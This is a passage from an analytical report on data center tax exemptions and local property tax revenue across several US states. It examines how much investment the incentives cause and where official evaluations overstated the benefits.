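Virginia came close to shutting down its government in 2026 over its tax exemption for data centers. Democrats controlled the governor's office and both houses of the legislature, but the two houses disagreed. The Senate wanted to end the exemption in 2027, eight years early, and expected this to raise more than $1.9 billion in state and local revenue over two years. The House wanted to keep it and require cleaner energy. The legislature adjourned in March without passing a budget.

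Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats argued that repeal would amount to breaking a contract (Aton, 2026, *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*). They had some basis, since each operator signs an agreement with the state's economic development agency that sets minimum investment and job targets. A company that met its targets and planned its spending around a 2035 end date could fairly complain. The argument is much weaker for companies that have not signed yet. A state could honor existing agreements and close the program to newcomers, but then most of the savings would arrive slowly.

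In June the two sides agreed to keep the exemption but tax the electricity that data centers use, at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center that drew 100 megawatts all year would owe about $9.6 million. The tax lasts two years, and the state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds anything above that. The cap is less than a third of what the exemption was worth in fiscal 2025. Data centers would reach it by using about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, a constant draw of about 6,200 megawatts.

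The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, responded that Virginia was "no longer a reliable partner," even though its members had kept the exemption. A legislative panel must study data center taxes before the 2027 session, and Senator Danica Roem plans to again propose repealing the exemption.

Ohio's legislature voted in 2025 to end the exemption, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed the repeal. In May 2026, after the true cost became public, he paused the exemption for new applicants. Fortune (2026) reported that business groups and unions warned the pause could send investment to other states. In June, Senate leaders pulled a bill that would have made new tax breaks smaller, because House Republicans wanted to abolish them.

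Neither the pause nor the bill would affect companies that already have agreements. Amazon, Meta and Google each received a 15-year exemption that extends to 40 years if the company invests $8 billion in Ohio, according to an article on the Ohio House website. In 2025 alone, data center companies bought at least $27 billion of exempt equipment and materials in the state, though $8 billion probably sounded like an enormous sum when the state signed the contracts.

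Washington has gone further and begun removing the exemption. A law signed in the spring of 2026 ended it for replacement and refurbished servers from July 1 but kept it for new data centers (Plautz, *Washington state to end some data center tax incentives*, 2026). On November 30, Governor Bob Ferguson said he would propose ending the remaining exemption in his 2027–29 budget, which would require the legislature's approval (Washington Governor's Office, *Governor Ferguson announces plan to end data center tax breaks*, 2026).

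Governors in Nebraska, Illinois and Massachusetts have also announced pauses. The largest fight may come in Texas. Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, voted for the state's exemption in 2013 but plans to file a bill in 2027 to reform or repeal it. "No tax exemption should operate on autopilot," she said at the July hearing. Holland & Knight expects legislators to consider ending the exemption for existing projects too, which would raise the contract argument in a state that has 138 certified data centers and adds more every month.

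## Do the tax breaks cause the investment?

Whether a state would gain money by ending its exemption depends mainly on how many data centers would come without it. Nobody can observe this, because a company that picks a site with a tax break doesn't reveal what it would have done otherwise. Evaluators estimate the "but-for share", the share of data centers that would not have come without the exemption. Official estimates range from 24 to 90 percent.

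Some widely quoted figures are calculated without estimating how much of the investment the incentives caused. Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, a University of Georgia study for that state's auditors, note that Good Jobs First seems to count all forgone revenue as a loss, as if the incentives had caused none of the investment. A study for Ohio's chamber of commerce found that data center incentives there produced $2.10 in state and local tax for every $1 forgone. Its totals, $5.2 billion in tax and a net gain of $2.7 billion, add up only if the incentives get credit for all the tax that data centers generated. If the incentives had caused only 35 percent of the investment, for example, the $2.10 would fall to about 74 cents.

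### Research on incentives in general

In 2018 Timothy Bartik, an economist at the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, reviewed 30 studies of American state and local incentives. He concluded that a typical incentive changes the decisions of between 2 and 25 percent of the companies that receive it. The rest would have made a similar choice without the incentive. Bartik also thought that many of the studies overestimated the effect.

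Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar, in *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (2020), compared places that won large subsidised projects with the runners-up. The winners gained about 1,500 jobs in the subsidised company's industry, roughly what the average deal promised, but Slattery and Zidar found no strong evidence of wider economic growth. Their comparison measures the effect of getting the company, but doesn't show whether the subsidy was the reason it came.

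In a 2018 study of a Texas program that cut school property taxes for large projects, Nathan Jensen estimated that at least 85 percent of the projects would have gone to Texas anyway.

Data centers may respond more strongly to tax breaks than the factories and offices in most of this research. Servers are their largest cost, so an exemption from a 6 percent sales tax saves a lot, and a site for training AI models can be far from its users. But developers cannot build where there is no power, and Justice and Shepherd put electricity at about three-quarters of a typical data center's operating expenses. They also say that companies first rule out places with natural hazards, poor infrastructure or expensive electricity, and usually consider tax breaks only once they have a short list.

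A tax break can still decide which state is chosen at that stage, but only if the states on the list offer different terms. Industry sources told the Georgia researchers that an exemption might not "seal the deal" but that the lack of one could "kill the deal." Because at least 37 states offer some kind of tax break, adopting an exemption may bring a state little new investment, even if a state that repealed its exemption while others kept theirs would lose a lot.

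### Where the official shares come from

The easiest way to find out is to ask the companies. According to News-Press NOW, data center representatives unanimously told Virginia's JLARC for its 2024 review that letting the tax exemption expire would hurt the state. They may have been right, but they also had a lot of money at stake.

Even in a well-documented case, it can be hard to tell whether a tax break caused the investment. In 2009 Apple was choosing between North Carolina and Virginia for the data center it eventually built in Maiden, North Carolina. When Apple indicated it was leaning toward Virginia, North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades. Apple then chose North Carolina. The tax break may have won the project, or Apple may have preferred North Carolina all along and bargained well.

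Evaluators can also borrow another state's estimate of how much investment a tax break caused. By 2019, Virginia's data center exemption had cost the state about $417 million over eight fiscal years, according to *JLARC Examines Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives*, a summary by the state's association of counties. A review that year by JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, attributed 90 percent of the investment to the exemption. When Georgia first evaluated its own exemption in 2022, so few companies had used it that confidentiality rules kept their data out of the study. Hardee, Hill and Shepherd (2022), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, used Virginia's 90 percent instead, partly because it matched what people in the industry had told them.

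For Georgia's next evaluation, Justice and Shepherd were able to compare states. The revenue department gave them information on 34 data centers, and the consultancy Aterio supplied a list of data centers in all 50 states. Their statistical method, a fixed effects regression, looked at changes within each state over time so that permanent differences between states, such as climate, didn't affect the result. They also adjusted for electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers. They concluded that the exemption was responsible for 30 percent of data center activity in Georgia and that the rest would have happened without it.

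The regression is a better basis than interviews or a borrowed number, but it has serious weaknesses. It measures data center activity by employment, which the researchers estimated mainly from floor area, and AI servers can put far more investment in the same space. Few states lack an exemption, which leaves few for comparison. States may also pass exemptions when developers are already interested, which would make the policy look more effective than it is. Justice and Shepherd publish no margin of error, and they apply the same 30 percent to every year from 2018 to 2030.

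The same two researchers evaluated Minnesota's exemption for that state's Legislative Budget Office in *Tax Expenditure Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025). They estimated that Minnesota's but-for share fell from 50 percent in 2013 to 24 percent in 2024. They attribute the fall to competition from neighbouring states, which passed exemptions of their own or made existing ones easier to get. That is plausible, but the study does not independently confirm the Georgia result, because it uses the same data supplier and a similar model.

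Virginia's estimate of 90 percent is hard to reconcile with these results. The true share could differ between states, and it was probably higher when fewer states had exemptions. But the estimate for Minnesota was only 50 percent in 2013, and northern Virginia has fibre networks, federal customers and experienced builders that would attract data centers even without a tax break. Tommie Shepherd, who worked on both of Georgia's evaluations, lowered his estimate from 90 percent to 30 once he had better data. Georgia's true share could plausibly be 15 or 50 percent, but an estimate of 90 would need much stronger evidence than anyone has published.

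### How Georgia's first summary overstated the jobs

Georgia's auditors published a short summary of the new evaluation on Christmas Eve 2025. They credited data centers with 28,350 construction-related jobs, 5,471 operations jobs and about $4.2 billion added to the state's economy. WABE's early story on the findings was headlined *State report says data centers a boon to economy despite tax giveaway*.

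In January the auditors cut the figures by more than two-thirds:

| | First summary | Revised summary |
|---|---|---|
| Construction-related jobs | 28,350 | 8,505 |
| Jobs from operations | 5,471 | 1,641 |
| Value added by construction | $3.4 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Value added by operations | $823 million | $247 million |

The auditors did not explain the mistake, GPB reported, but each revised number is 30 percent of the original, which shows what happened. The full evaluation has tables for all data center activity in Georgia, and the first summary used those totals without applying the but-for share. GPB then wrote that data centers had "actually produced" the smaller number of jobs, which isn't quite right either. The researchers estimated that Georgia's data centers supported nearly 34,000 jobs, of which only about 10,100 were due to the exemption.

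The correction affects whether the exemption looks like a good use of money. Justice and Shepherd estimated that if Georgia had collected the tax and spent it on its usual mix of schools, health care and other services, the spending would have supported about 10,400 jobs. The exemption seemed to support more than three times that many in the first summary, but slightly fewer than 10,400 in the revised one.

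The revised summary, the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), still has a mistake. It lists the fiscal return, the share of forgone revenue that the state recovers through other taxes, as 4 percent. But the same page lists $474.2 million in forgone revenue and $41.5 million in new tax, a return of about 9 percent. The full evaluation has the same dollar amounts but no 4 percent return. The number may have been copied by mistake from the title of the full evaluation's table on the alternative use of the money, where "4%" probably refers to Georgia's state sales tax rate.

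### When would Georgia's exemption pay for itself?

Justice and Shepherd subtract all $474.2 million of forgone revenue from the $41.5 million in new tax, for a net loss of $432.6 million in 2025. But if 30 percent of the data centers would have gone elsewhere without the exemption, Georgia could never have collected sales tax from them. Late in their evaluation, the researchers acknowledge that whether the revenue is really forgone depends on the share of data centers that came only because of the exemption, which is unknown.

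A consistent calculation applies *b*, the share of investment that the exemption attracted, to both the losses and the gains. Georgia loses sales tax only on purchases that companies would have made there anyway, or (1 − *b*) × $474.2 million. It gains other taxes, such as income tax on construction workers' wages, only from data centers that the exemption attracted. Those taxes came to $41.5 million at a share of 0.30, so they would be about $138 million if the exemption had attracted every data center, and the gain is *b* × $138 million.

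The exemption breaks even when the two amounts are equal:

(1 − *b*) × 474.2 = *b* × 138

*b* = 474.2 ÷ (474.2 + 138) ≈ 0.77

| But-for share | Sales tax lost | Other tax gained | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $474 million | $0 | −$474 million |
| 10% | $427 million | $14 million | −$413 million |
| 30% | $332 million | $42 million | −$290 million |
| 50% | $237 million | $69 million | −$168 million |
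| 77.4% | $107 million | $107 million | $0 |
| 90% | $47 million | $125 million | +$77 million |
| 100% | $0 | $138 million | +$138 million |

If the exemption caused 30 percent of the data center investment in Georgia, as the researchers estimated, it cost the state about $290 million, a third less than the official figure. If it had caused 90 percent, the share estimated for Virginia, Georgia would have made money from it.

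Georgia's 2022 evaluation shows how much the method matters. Hardee and colleagues assumed that 90 percent of the data centers came because of the exemption, but they still subtracted all $50.2 million of expected forgone revenue from $14.8 million in new tax, which gave a projected loss of $35.4 million for 2025. Under their assumption, the state would have collected only about $5 million of that forgone revenue without the exemption, so it would have come out almost $10 million ahead.

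The calculation assumes that other taxes rise in proportion to the share, and that companies that would have come anyway would have bought just as much equipment at the full tax rate. The second assumption is doubtful in Georgia because data centers can also use an exemption for technology companies that spend at least $15 million a year on computer equipment. Under that exemption, they would pay a tenth of the state sales tax on the first $15 million and nothing on the rest, according to *Computer equipment tax break yields little return for Georgia* (Tagami, 2026). As long as it exists, ending only the data center exemption would recover much less than the table suggests.

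The table also covers only one year of state taxes. Counting local property tax would lower the break-even share, and counting the cost of public services for the new workers would raise it. The result also differs by state. Minnesota gave up $68.7 million in 2024 and gained $14.7 million in other taxes, at an estimated share of 24 percent. By the same method, its exemption would have broken even at a share of about 53 percent.

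### Good for the economy, bad for the budget

Supporters usually cite the economic return, which compares the tax revenue a state gives up with the value added to its economy. Value added is a project's contribution to the state's gross domestic product, including wages, profits and some business taxes. The Georgia researchers estimated it with an input-output model, which applies multipliers to a project's spending to predict the further business and household spending it generates.

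The two returns can be very different for the same program:

| Evaluation | Tax returned per $1 forgone | Added to the economy per $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia, 2022 | $0.29 | $10.50 |
| Georgia, 2025 | $0.09 | $2.86 |
| Minnesota, 2025 | $0.18 | $0.98 |
| Virginia, earlier reviews | $0.48 | $10.00 |
| Virginia, November 2026 | $0.22 | $6.00 |

Georgia's tax figures are for 2025, and Minnesota's figure covers 2011 to 2024. The evaluators also define the cost slightly differently, so small differences between states mean little.

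Georgia collects only about three cents in tax for each dollar of value added, so its treasury lost money even though the economy gained. A construction firm or an electrician can earn a lot from a project that leaves the state with less to spend on schools.

An economic return above $1 isn't enough to make a tax break worthwhile, since the state could have spent the money on something else. Justice and Shepherd estimate that public services in Georgia add about $1.32 to the economy for each dollar spent. By the same but-for calculation, the exemption adds more to Georgia's economy than public spending would if it causes more than about 12 percent of the investment. It pays for itself in tax revenue only if it causes more than 77 percent. Between those two shares, a range that includes the researchers' 30 percent, supporters can correctly say the exemption is good for the economy even though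 opponents are also right that it is bad for the budget. Bartik's range of 2 to 25 percent falls on both sides of the 12 percent threshold, so even the economic case is uncertain.

The 12 percent threshold is also generous to the exemption. Labor income made up only about 62 percent of the value added in Georgia, and much of the rest is profit, which may go to shareholders in other states. Most of the benefit comes from construction. Justice and Shepherd get a high return partly because they assume that companies will keep starting new data centers through 2030, and they note that the economic impact of any single data center drops sharply after it opens.

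In Minnesota, the estimated benefit of the tax exemption fell as construction slowed. Most of the subsidised projects began between 2012 and 2014, and state officials reported no newly qualifying data centers after 2020. The value added that the researchers attributed to the exemption fell from $254 million in 2013 to $21 million in 2024, when the state gave up $68.7 million in tax. They estimated an overall return of 98 cents per dollar, compared with $1.19 for public spending. Their yearly figures produce 98 cents only if they include 2011 and 2012, when companies were building but the state had not yet given up any tax. From 2013 onward, the return was about 83 cents.

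Buying computers without constructing anything adds even less to the economy. In November 2026, University of Georgia researchers reported on the state's exemption for computer equipment. Tagami writes that they expected it to add at most 47 cents to the economy for each dollar of tax revenue the state gave up, partly because about 82 percent of the tax break would go to goods from out of state. They also thought companies would probably buy most of the equipment anyway, since established businesses have to replace old machines. That supports treating replacement servers differently from new data centers.

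### Does Virginia's exemption beat the state's other incentives?

Dwayne Yancey, founding editor of the Virginia news site Cardinal News, has made one of the more careful defences of an exemption. He asked whether it does better than the other things Virginia spends incentive money on, and used JLARC's own figures to answer:

| Per $1 million of incentive | Jobs | GDP | Personal income |
|---|---|---|---|
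| Grants | 137 | $28.7 million | $15.1 million |
| Data center exemption | 84 | $10.0 million | $6.1 million |

Virginia's data center exemption ranked second among the five categories of incentive that JLARC compared. It returned 48 cents in state revenue per dollar, while the state's other tax exemptions returned 17 cents. JLARC also scored 75 programs on economic benefits and revenue. Nineteen received the highest score on both, and the data center exemption was the only tax exemption among them.

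These comparisons give Virginia a reason to look at its weaker tax breaks before this one. But Yancey overstates the case by describing the $6.1 million in personal income as a 6.1-to-1 return on the state's investment. That income goes to workers and business owners, and the state treasury was still losing 52 cents on the dollar by JLARC's count. Virginia's other tax exemptions are also a weak standard of comparison. Grants did much better, which JLARC's *Economic Development Incentives 2024* (2024) attributes partly to their focus on industries with high wages and large multipliers. Most grants also require companies to commit to jobs and investment, as the data center exemption does.

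The ranking also depends on the but-for share. If evaluators credit the exemption with 90 percent of data center investment but use shares closer to Bartik's for other programs, data centers get a large advantage in the ranking. If the 84 jobs assume a share of 90 percent, they would fall to 28 at Georgia's 30 percent. The average Virginia incentive adds 58 jobs per $1 million, according to *Primary documents*, an unofficial set of notes on JLARC's 2024 review.

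The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, makes a weaker version of the argument. Its *JLARC statement* treats the 2024 review as further proof that the exemption works, and cites the 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion in GDP that data centers support in Virginia each year. Those figures cover the whole industry, including any data centers that would have been built without the exemption, so using them to judge the exemption repeats the mistake in Georgia's first summary.

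JLARC's newest figures are much less favorable. In November 2026 its staff reported that the exemption cost an average of $811.5 million a year, while the business activity it attracted brought in $179.4 million a year in state taxes, a gap of $632.1 million, according to Potomac Local News. Each $1 million in forgone tax revenue now produced 29 jobs and $6 million for the state's economy, according to Scott (2026), in *JLARC*, a radio station's report on the findings.

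Jobs per dollar fell by 65 percent, tax revenue by 54 percent and GDP by 40 percent. A lower but-for share can't be the whole reason, because it would have reduced all three by the same proportion, as would a higher estimate of the exemption's cost. Higher wages may explain some of the difference, because the same spending then supports fewer jobs. Companies may also be spending a larger share on imported AI servers and a smaller share on construction.

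Whether the $632.1 million gap is a real loss depends on how much of the investment the tax break caused. If the $179.4 million in new tax was calculated using the 90 percent share from JLARC's 2019 review, Virginia would never have collected most of the forgone revenue without the tax break. The state would have lost about $81 million a year in sales tax and come out roughly $98 million ahead. If the true share is 30 percent, the same figures imply a loss of about $508 million a year. Legislators who quote the return of 22 cents per dollar of forgone revenue without knowing the share don't know whether the state gained or lost money.

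### What happens when nobody builds

In 2022 Washington State extended its tax exemption for data centers to King, Pierce and Snohomish counties, which include Seattle and its suburbs. The legislative auditors' *2026 tax preference review* (Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas, 2026) found that data center owners and tenants there had saved an estimated $42.4 million since 2023. They had used the exemption only to refurbish existing data centers, and no company had built a new one in the three counties.

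The companies reported adding 53 permanent jobs and supporting nearly 300 temporary construction jobs. The forgone tax came to about $800,000 per permanent job. The auditors recommended letting the exemption expire. The legislature had recently restricted it to new construction, and the auditors thought it increasingly unlikely that anyone would build under those terms.

This review shows, without a regression, that the exemption attracted no new data centers to those three counties. It doesn't settle whether the tax break prompted the refurbishments. Data centers paid more property tax after refurbishment, but some owners would surely have modernised old buildings without the tax break. The result also may not apply elsewhere, because land near Seattle is expensive and rural Washington offered cheaper sites with an exemption of their own.

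Yancey argues that the only way to know for sure whether Virginia needs its exemption is to end it and see who leaves, which he considers too drastic. A repeal would be better evidence than any of the models, but it would take years to interpret because companies would probably finish campuses they had already started. Georgia would be a poor place to try it unless legislators also ended the exemption for computer equipment. The researchers expect that if only the data center exemption lapsed, data centers would switch to the computer equipment exemption, and purchases under it would rise from $4.5 billion in 2031 to $28.2 billion in 2032.

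Some people who favor repeal want the revenue, while others want fewer data centers. JLARC's 2024 review listed letting the exemption expire as a way to slow the industry's growth and energy demand, according to VACo's *Comprehensive JLARC study on data centers highlights positive impacts to Virginia economy*. That would work only if a large share of the investment depends on the exemption, and the state would then lose most of the expected tax revenue along with the data centers. If only a small share depends on it, most of the data centers would still come and the state would collect a lot of revenue.

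## How much tax revenue do host communities receive?

A county can gain from a data center even while its state loses money on the sales tax exemption, because most property tax goes to local governments. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data centers promise tax gains for Georgia. But are they delivering?*, Christopher Kimm, an executive at the data center company Equinix, described the exemption as moving the tax from the state to the local level. That description is reasonable for a county whose data centers pay full property tax, but not for the rest of the state.

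A data center's yearly property tax bill starts with the market value of its land, buildings and equipment. Officials multiply that value by the share that state law taxes, then by the combined rate of the local governments, and subtract any abatement. Some projects make a payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT) instead. Local governments may also collect permit fees, franchise fees and sales tax on electricity. Only five states offer partial property tax abatements for data centers, according to *VT Data Center Overview*, a National Conference of State Legislatures presentation (McWard, 2026), so local governments negotiate most of these breaks.

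### What a complex near Atlanta owes

Georgia has one of the few official estimates of what local governments keep. Justice and Shepherd obtained data on four large projects in metro Atlanta, with nine buildings and $6.5 billion of investment between them. To avoid revealing any one company's terms, they averaged the projects into a "representative" complex of three buildings. Georgia taxes 40 percent of market value, and the average local rate was 3.68 percent, which gives these amounts:

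| Part of the complex | Market value | Full yearly tax |
|---|---|---|
| Land | $26.1 million | $0.4 million |
| Buildings | $451.7 million | $6.6 million |
| Equipment | $1.81 billion | $26.6 million |
| Total | $2.28 billion | $33.6 million |

Abatements reduce tax revenue in these four places by an average of $5.9 million a year, according to the state auditors' summary of Justice and Shepherd. Local governments still collect about $27.8 million, or about 83 percent of what they would collect without the abatements.

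Other deals in the area have been more generous. The Development Authority of Fulton County gave a Microsoft data center in Union City a $75 million tax break and estimated that local governments would still collect $198 million. The abatement is about 27 percent, compared with about 33 percent for the Edged Atlanta complex, based on the authority's figures.

The researchers also calculated the $27.8 million from values and tax rates, and did not check it against tax receipts. They could not tell whether the abatements had attracted the projects, because they had too little data to estimate, for any county, the share that would not have come without them. If a company would have picked the same county anyway, the abated $5.9 million a year was simply lost revenue.

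### How the revenue falls as servers age

Almost four-fifths of the Atlanta complex's tax comes from equipment, and assessors reduce the taxable value of equipment every year. Counties in northern Virginia generally tax computers at about half of their purchase price in the first year and about 5 percent by the fifth. At Loudoun County's rate of $4.15 per $100 of taxable value, $1 billion of new servers would bring in:

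| Year | Share of purchase price taxed | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $20.8 million |
| 2 | 35% | $14.5 million |
| 3 | 20% | $8.3 million |
| 4 | 10% | $4.2 million |
| 5 | 5% | $2.1 million |

The tax averages about $10 million a year, less than half of the first year's amount. When a company replaces its servers at the same price, the schedule starts again. Justice and Shepherd say that companies typically replace servers every three to five years. The average rises to $14.5 million with a three-year cycle and falls to $8.6 million with a six-year cycle. When a company keeps its servers longer, the state forgoes less sales tax, but the county collects less property tax.

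If the Atlanta complex's equipment lost value at the same pace, its full tax bill would drop from $33.6 million in the first year to less than $10 million in the fifth, averaging about $20 million. The real decline would probably be slower, because Georgia has its own depreciation schedule and electrical equipment lasts longer than servers. But multiplying the first year's bill by 20 would still greatly overestimate 20 years of revenue.

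The decline is hard to see in a county where construction is booming, because companies keep adding new servers at the top of the depreciation schedule, but it becomes visible when they stop buying.

### Loudoun County, Virginia

Loudoun County, near Washington, D.C., collects more revenue from data centers than any other host community in the country. Data centers provided 38 percent of the county's revenue in 2025, according to a National Taxpayers Union study described in Power 107's *Cautionary advice to governments granting overzealous tax breaks*. The study projected more than $1.3 billion from the tax on equipment alone in 2026.

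Homeowners have clearly benefited. The county taxed real estate at more than $1 per $100 of value as recently as 2020. Its budget for fiscal year 2027 keeps the rate at $0.805, the Blue Ridge Leader reports. Part of the drop reflects rising home prices, which let the county collect the same amount at a lower rate. Higher home values can also cancel out the savings from a lower rate. The average homeowner will pay about $141 more in 2026 even though the rate has not changed. The county is also cutting its tax rate on vehicles, to $3.09 per $100 in 2026 and $2.94 in 2027, while the rate on data center equipment stays at $4.15.

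NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, argues that a Loudoun homeowner's tax bill would nearly double without data centers. That looks high. If data centers provide 38 percent of revenue and all other taxpayers replaced it in proportion to what they pay now, their bills would rise by about 61 percent. Homeowners' bills would nearly double only if they covered much more than their share of the lost revenue.

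The claim also assumes that Loudoun would spend as much without the money, which is unlikely. County departments' spending grew by an average of 8 percent a year in fiscal years 2018 to 2022 and 10 percent in 2023 to 2027, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), which uses figures from the county's budget office. The newest budget adds 234 staff positions and another $105 million for schools. Residents have received some of the benefit as lower tax rates and some as a bigger government.

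The overview also describes "extreme imbalances" in the tax base, where data centers make up 71 percent of business property. County leaders share the concern, and in 2023 they created a Revenue Stabilization Fund with a target of 10 percent of the yearly property tax from data centers. Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* reports that the fund stood at $80 million and that a proposed contribution of $47.7 million would bring it slightly above the target.

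The fund could cover only part of the loss from a serious slowdown in server purchases. Suppose companies normally replace a fifth of their servers every year, then buy none for one year and keep the old ones running. On the schedule above, the taxable value of their equipment would fall by more than a third, and the county would still have to pay the staff it had hired.

### Raising the rate after the data centers arrive

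Prince William County, Loudoun's neighbour, raised its tax rate on data centers' computer equipment from $3.70 per $100 in fiscal 2025 to $4.15 the next year, which officials expected to bring in another $18 million, according to WTOP's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers* (2025). That implies the tax had been raising roughly $150 million a year from data centers.

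For fiscal 2027 the county raised the equipment rate again, to $4.50, and cut the real estate rate from $0.906 to $0.865. A local supervisor writes in Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* that the average property owner will pay $56 less than the year before. The equipment rate increases show that a county keeps some bargaining power after construction if it has not fixed the rate in a contract. A company cannot easily move a building connected to the grid, although it can build its next one elsewhere.

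Prince William County is also becoming more dependent on data centers. They accounted for more than 90 percent of its commercial growth in 2025, and the equivalent of 563 megawatts was under construction at the end of that year, according to the county's *FY2027 Budget* (2026).

Local governments also have to decide how to pass data center revenue on to residents. Louisa County, in central Virginia, used it to lower the personal property tax rate. But a county supervisor opposes lowering the real estate rate, because data centers would also get that cut. He would rather send rebates to residents while businesses pay the full rate, according to Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate*.

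A smaller government inside a rich county may receive much less of the money. Leesburg, a town in Loudoun, used $2.96 million of data center equipment tax in its 2027 budget, according to the town's *Leesburg Town Council Adopts Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*. That is about 3 percent of the town's $95.2 million general fund. About half of the tax money went to extra pavement work.

### New Albany, Ohio

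New Albany, a suburb of Columbus, cannot raise revenue the way Loudoun does because Ohio localities do not tax servers. The city has attracted about 40 data centers. It takes the unusual approach of abating the tax on their buildings but not the land, while requiring each data center to generate as much yearly revenue for the city as offices or a factory would have on the same site.

NetChoice says companies can meet that minimum in several ways, including payroll tax, charges that grow with the property's value, and direct cash payments. The charges raised roughly $10 million in 2024, nearly a fifth of New Albany's general fund revenue, according to *The daunting economic decision on data centers* (Brown, 2026). One hyperscale data center brought in about $3.6 million, as much as the city's 2 percent income tax would collect from a company with a $178 million payroll.

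In NetChoice's slightly different account, a single data center generated $3.9 million, equal to the tax on a payroll of over $165 million. At a 2 percent tax rate, $3.9 million would require a payroll of $195 million. The two accounts may describe different years or data centers, but in both, a building with few workers generated millions in revenue.

Taxing the land has helped local schools, according to Jennifer Chrysler, New Albany's economic development director. In one case, she says, a company bought hundreds of acres, and the extra property tax let a school district go three years without asking voters for a new levy. Chrysler has an obvious interest in the policy looking good, but the mechanism is simple. Land does not wear out as servers do, and the tax starts before the company builds anything.

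The formula's weakness is that it uses offices as the comparison. It ensures that the city does as well as it would have with a different employer, but a data center can be worth far more than an office building of the same size, so the formula does not show how much revenue the city gave up by abating taxes on the buildings. A payment that fully compensates the city may also leave the schools with too little money.

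*25 Questions for States and Cities to Ask During a Moratorium* (Balu, 2026), a September checklist from the Urban Institute, warns that even substantial payments from developers may not make up for the tax a community would otherwise collect, according to Brown. A town weighing an offer therefore needs to compare the proposed payment, which developers tend to publicise, with the full tax bill for the same project.

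### Abilene and other large abatements in Texas

Abilene, Texas, gave away a much larger share, with an abatement that Power 107 puts at 86 percent. The city is home to the first campus of Stargate, the data center venture announced by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The tax abatements were the first in over a decade for both the city and Taylor County, according to a local account published by the Texas Economic Development Council.

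*Project Radiance* (2025), by the city's economic development body, the Development Corporation of Abilene, estimates that a $47 billion investment in eight buildings would bring the city $22.6 million a year for 20 years, equal to 32 percent of its current property tax revenue. The county would get $18 million a year, equal to 25 percent of its own. The city's annual revenue from the project would be less than 0.05 percent of the investment, so the estimate presumably accounts for the abatement and the falling value of the servers.

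The sheet omits both the abatement and the full tax bill. If the companies pay both governments 14 percent of the ordinary tax, the full bill would be about $290 million a year. The city and county would be giving up about $250 million of that to collect $41 million. This estimate is rough because the share abated may change over the 20 years.

Officials in Abilene could reply that collecting 14 percent of the taxes on an enormous project is better than collecting none. They would be right if the developers would otherwise have used a comparable site elsewhere. The $22.6 million can also be very useful to a city of 126,000 people, however much it gave up. But with a 70 percent abatement instead of 86 percent, the same project would pay the city and county about $87 million a year, more than twice as much.

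The 86 percent also applies to only part of the property tax bill. Texas law bars school districts from granting this kind of abatement, and they usually levy the largest part of the tax.

Crusoe, the company constructing the Abilene buildings, has since made a similar agreement with Haskell County, to the north. The contract covers a project whose first phase would cost about $1 billion. It abates part of the county's property tax but excludes the "interest and sinking" portion, which repays the county's debt. The two sides also agreed to include a statement that Crusoe would not develop the project without the abatement, but this is weak evidence of what Crusoe would have done.

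Commissioners in Guadalupe County, Texas, approved an abatement worth an estimated $500 million in April 2026 for a $14.5 billion project, according to The Real Deal's *Cloudburst secures tax breaks for Central Texas data center* (2026). AI Now Institute's *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives* advises local governments that grant abatements to limit them to 50 percent and about three years. Because servers are worth the most when they are new, even a three-year abatement can cover much of the tax on the first set. On the northern Virginia schedule, the first three years account for almost 88 percent of the five-year total.

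### The dispute over assessments in Fulton County

A community can lose revenue without granting any tax break if its assessor undervalues a data center. Julian Bene, a former board member of Atlanta's development authority, says this is happening in Fulton County. He accuses appraisers of ignoring the values developers give when they apply for tax breaks.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that the county values a four-building QTS campus at about $223 million, although company officials have called it a multibillion-dollar investment. The newspaper also found that a 200,000-square-foot DataBank data center is valued at $16 million, and that the company had paid $10.9 million for the site before it built anything.

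Some of the gap may arise because assessors usually list servers, which make up most of the investment, separately from land and buildings. But the QTS figure looks low even for land and buildings alone, at about $56 million a building, compared with about $159 million in the Georgia study's representative complex. The buildings may differ in size, so the low figure is worth questioning but does not prove a mistake.

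The complaint predates the AI boom. In 2018 the newspaper and a television station examined 264 large commercial property sales in the county. About two-thirds sold for at least 50 percent more than the county said they were worth that year.

Roderick Conley, the county's chief appraiser, replied that its commercial assessments follow state standards and passed the state's 2024 sales ratio study, which compares assessed values with sale prices. Because data centers rarely sell, a county could pass the study while undervaluing most of them, so the result answers the general complaint better than the one about data centers. At the average tax rate in the Georgia study, every $100 million of missed value costs local governments about $1.5 million a year.

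Data centers are hard for assessors to value. Lynn McKee, who directs Georgia State University's commercial real estate program, says nobody knows what a data center built to today's standards will be worth in five or ten years. A building designed for one generation of chips could need expensive changes to cool the next one, and its owner would then have good reason to argue for a lower assessed value.

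### State rules that reduce the local gain

State law can affect a town's tax revenue more than anything the town negotiates. If Georgia did not tax equipment, the representative complex would owe about $7 million a year in full property tax instead of $33.6 million. Officials in Ohio or Illinois who quote Loudoun's revenue to residents are citing money from an equipment tax that their own communities cannot levy.

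States can also limit how much localities collect from the property they tax. The American Planning Association's *Data Centers and the Future of Economic Development* warns that partial exemptions in state law reduce local revenue, and that new caps on property tax collections could reduce it further.

School funding is more complicated. Many states work out how much it should cost to educate a district's students, subtract what the district can raise from its own property, and pay the difference. A data center makes the district look richer, so its state aid falls. The size of the reduction depends on the formula:

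- Georgia subtracts roughly what a tax of half a percent on assessed property would raise. For the representative complex that is up to $4.6 million a year, or less if an abatement keeps some of the value off the tax roll. The district would still come out ahead.
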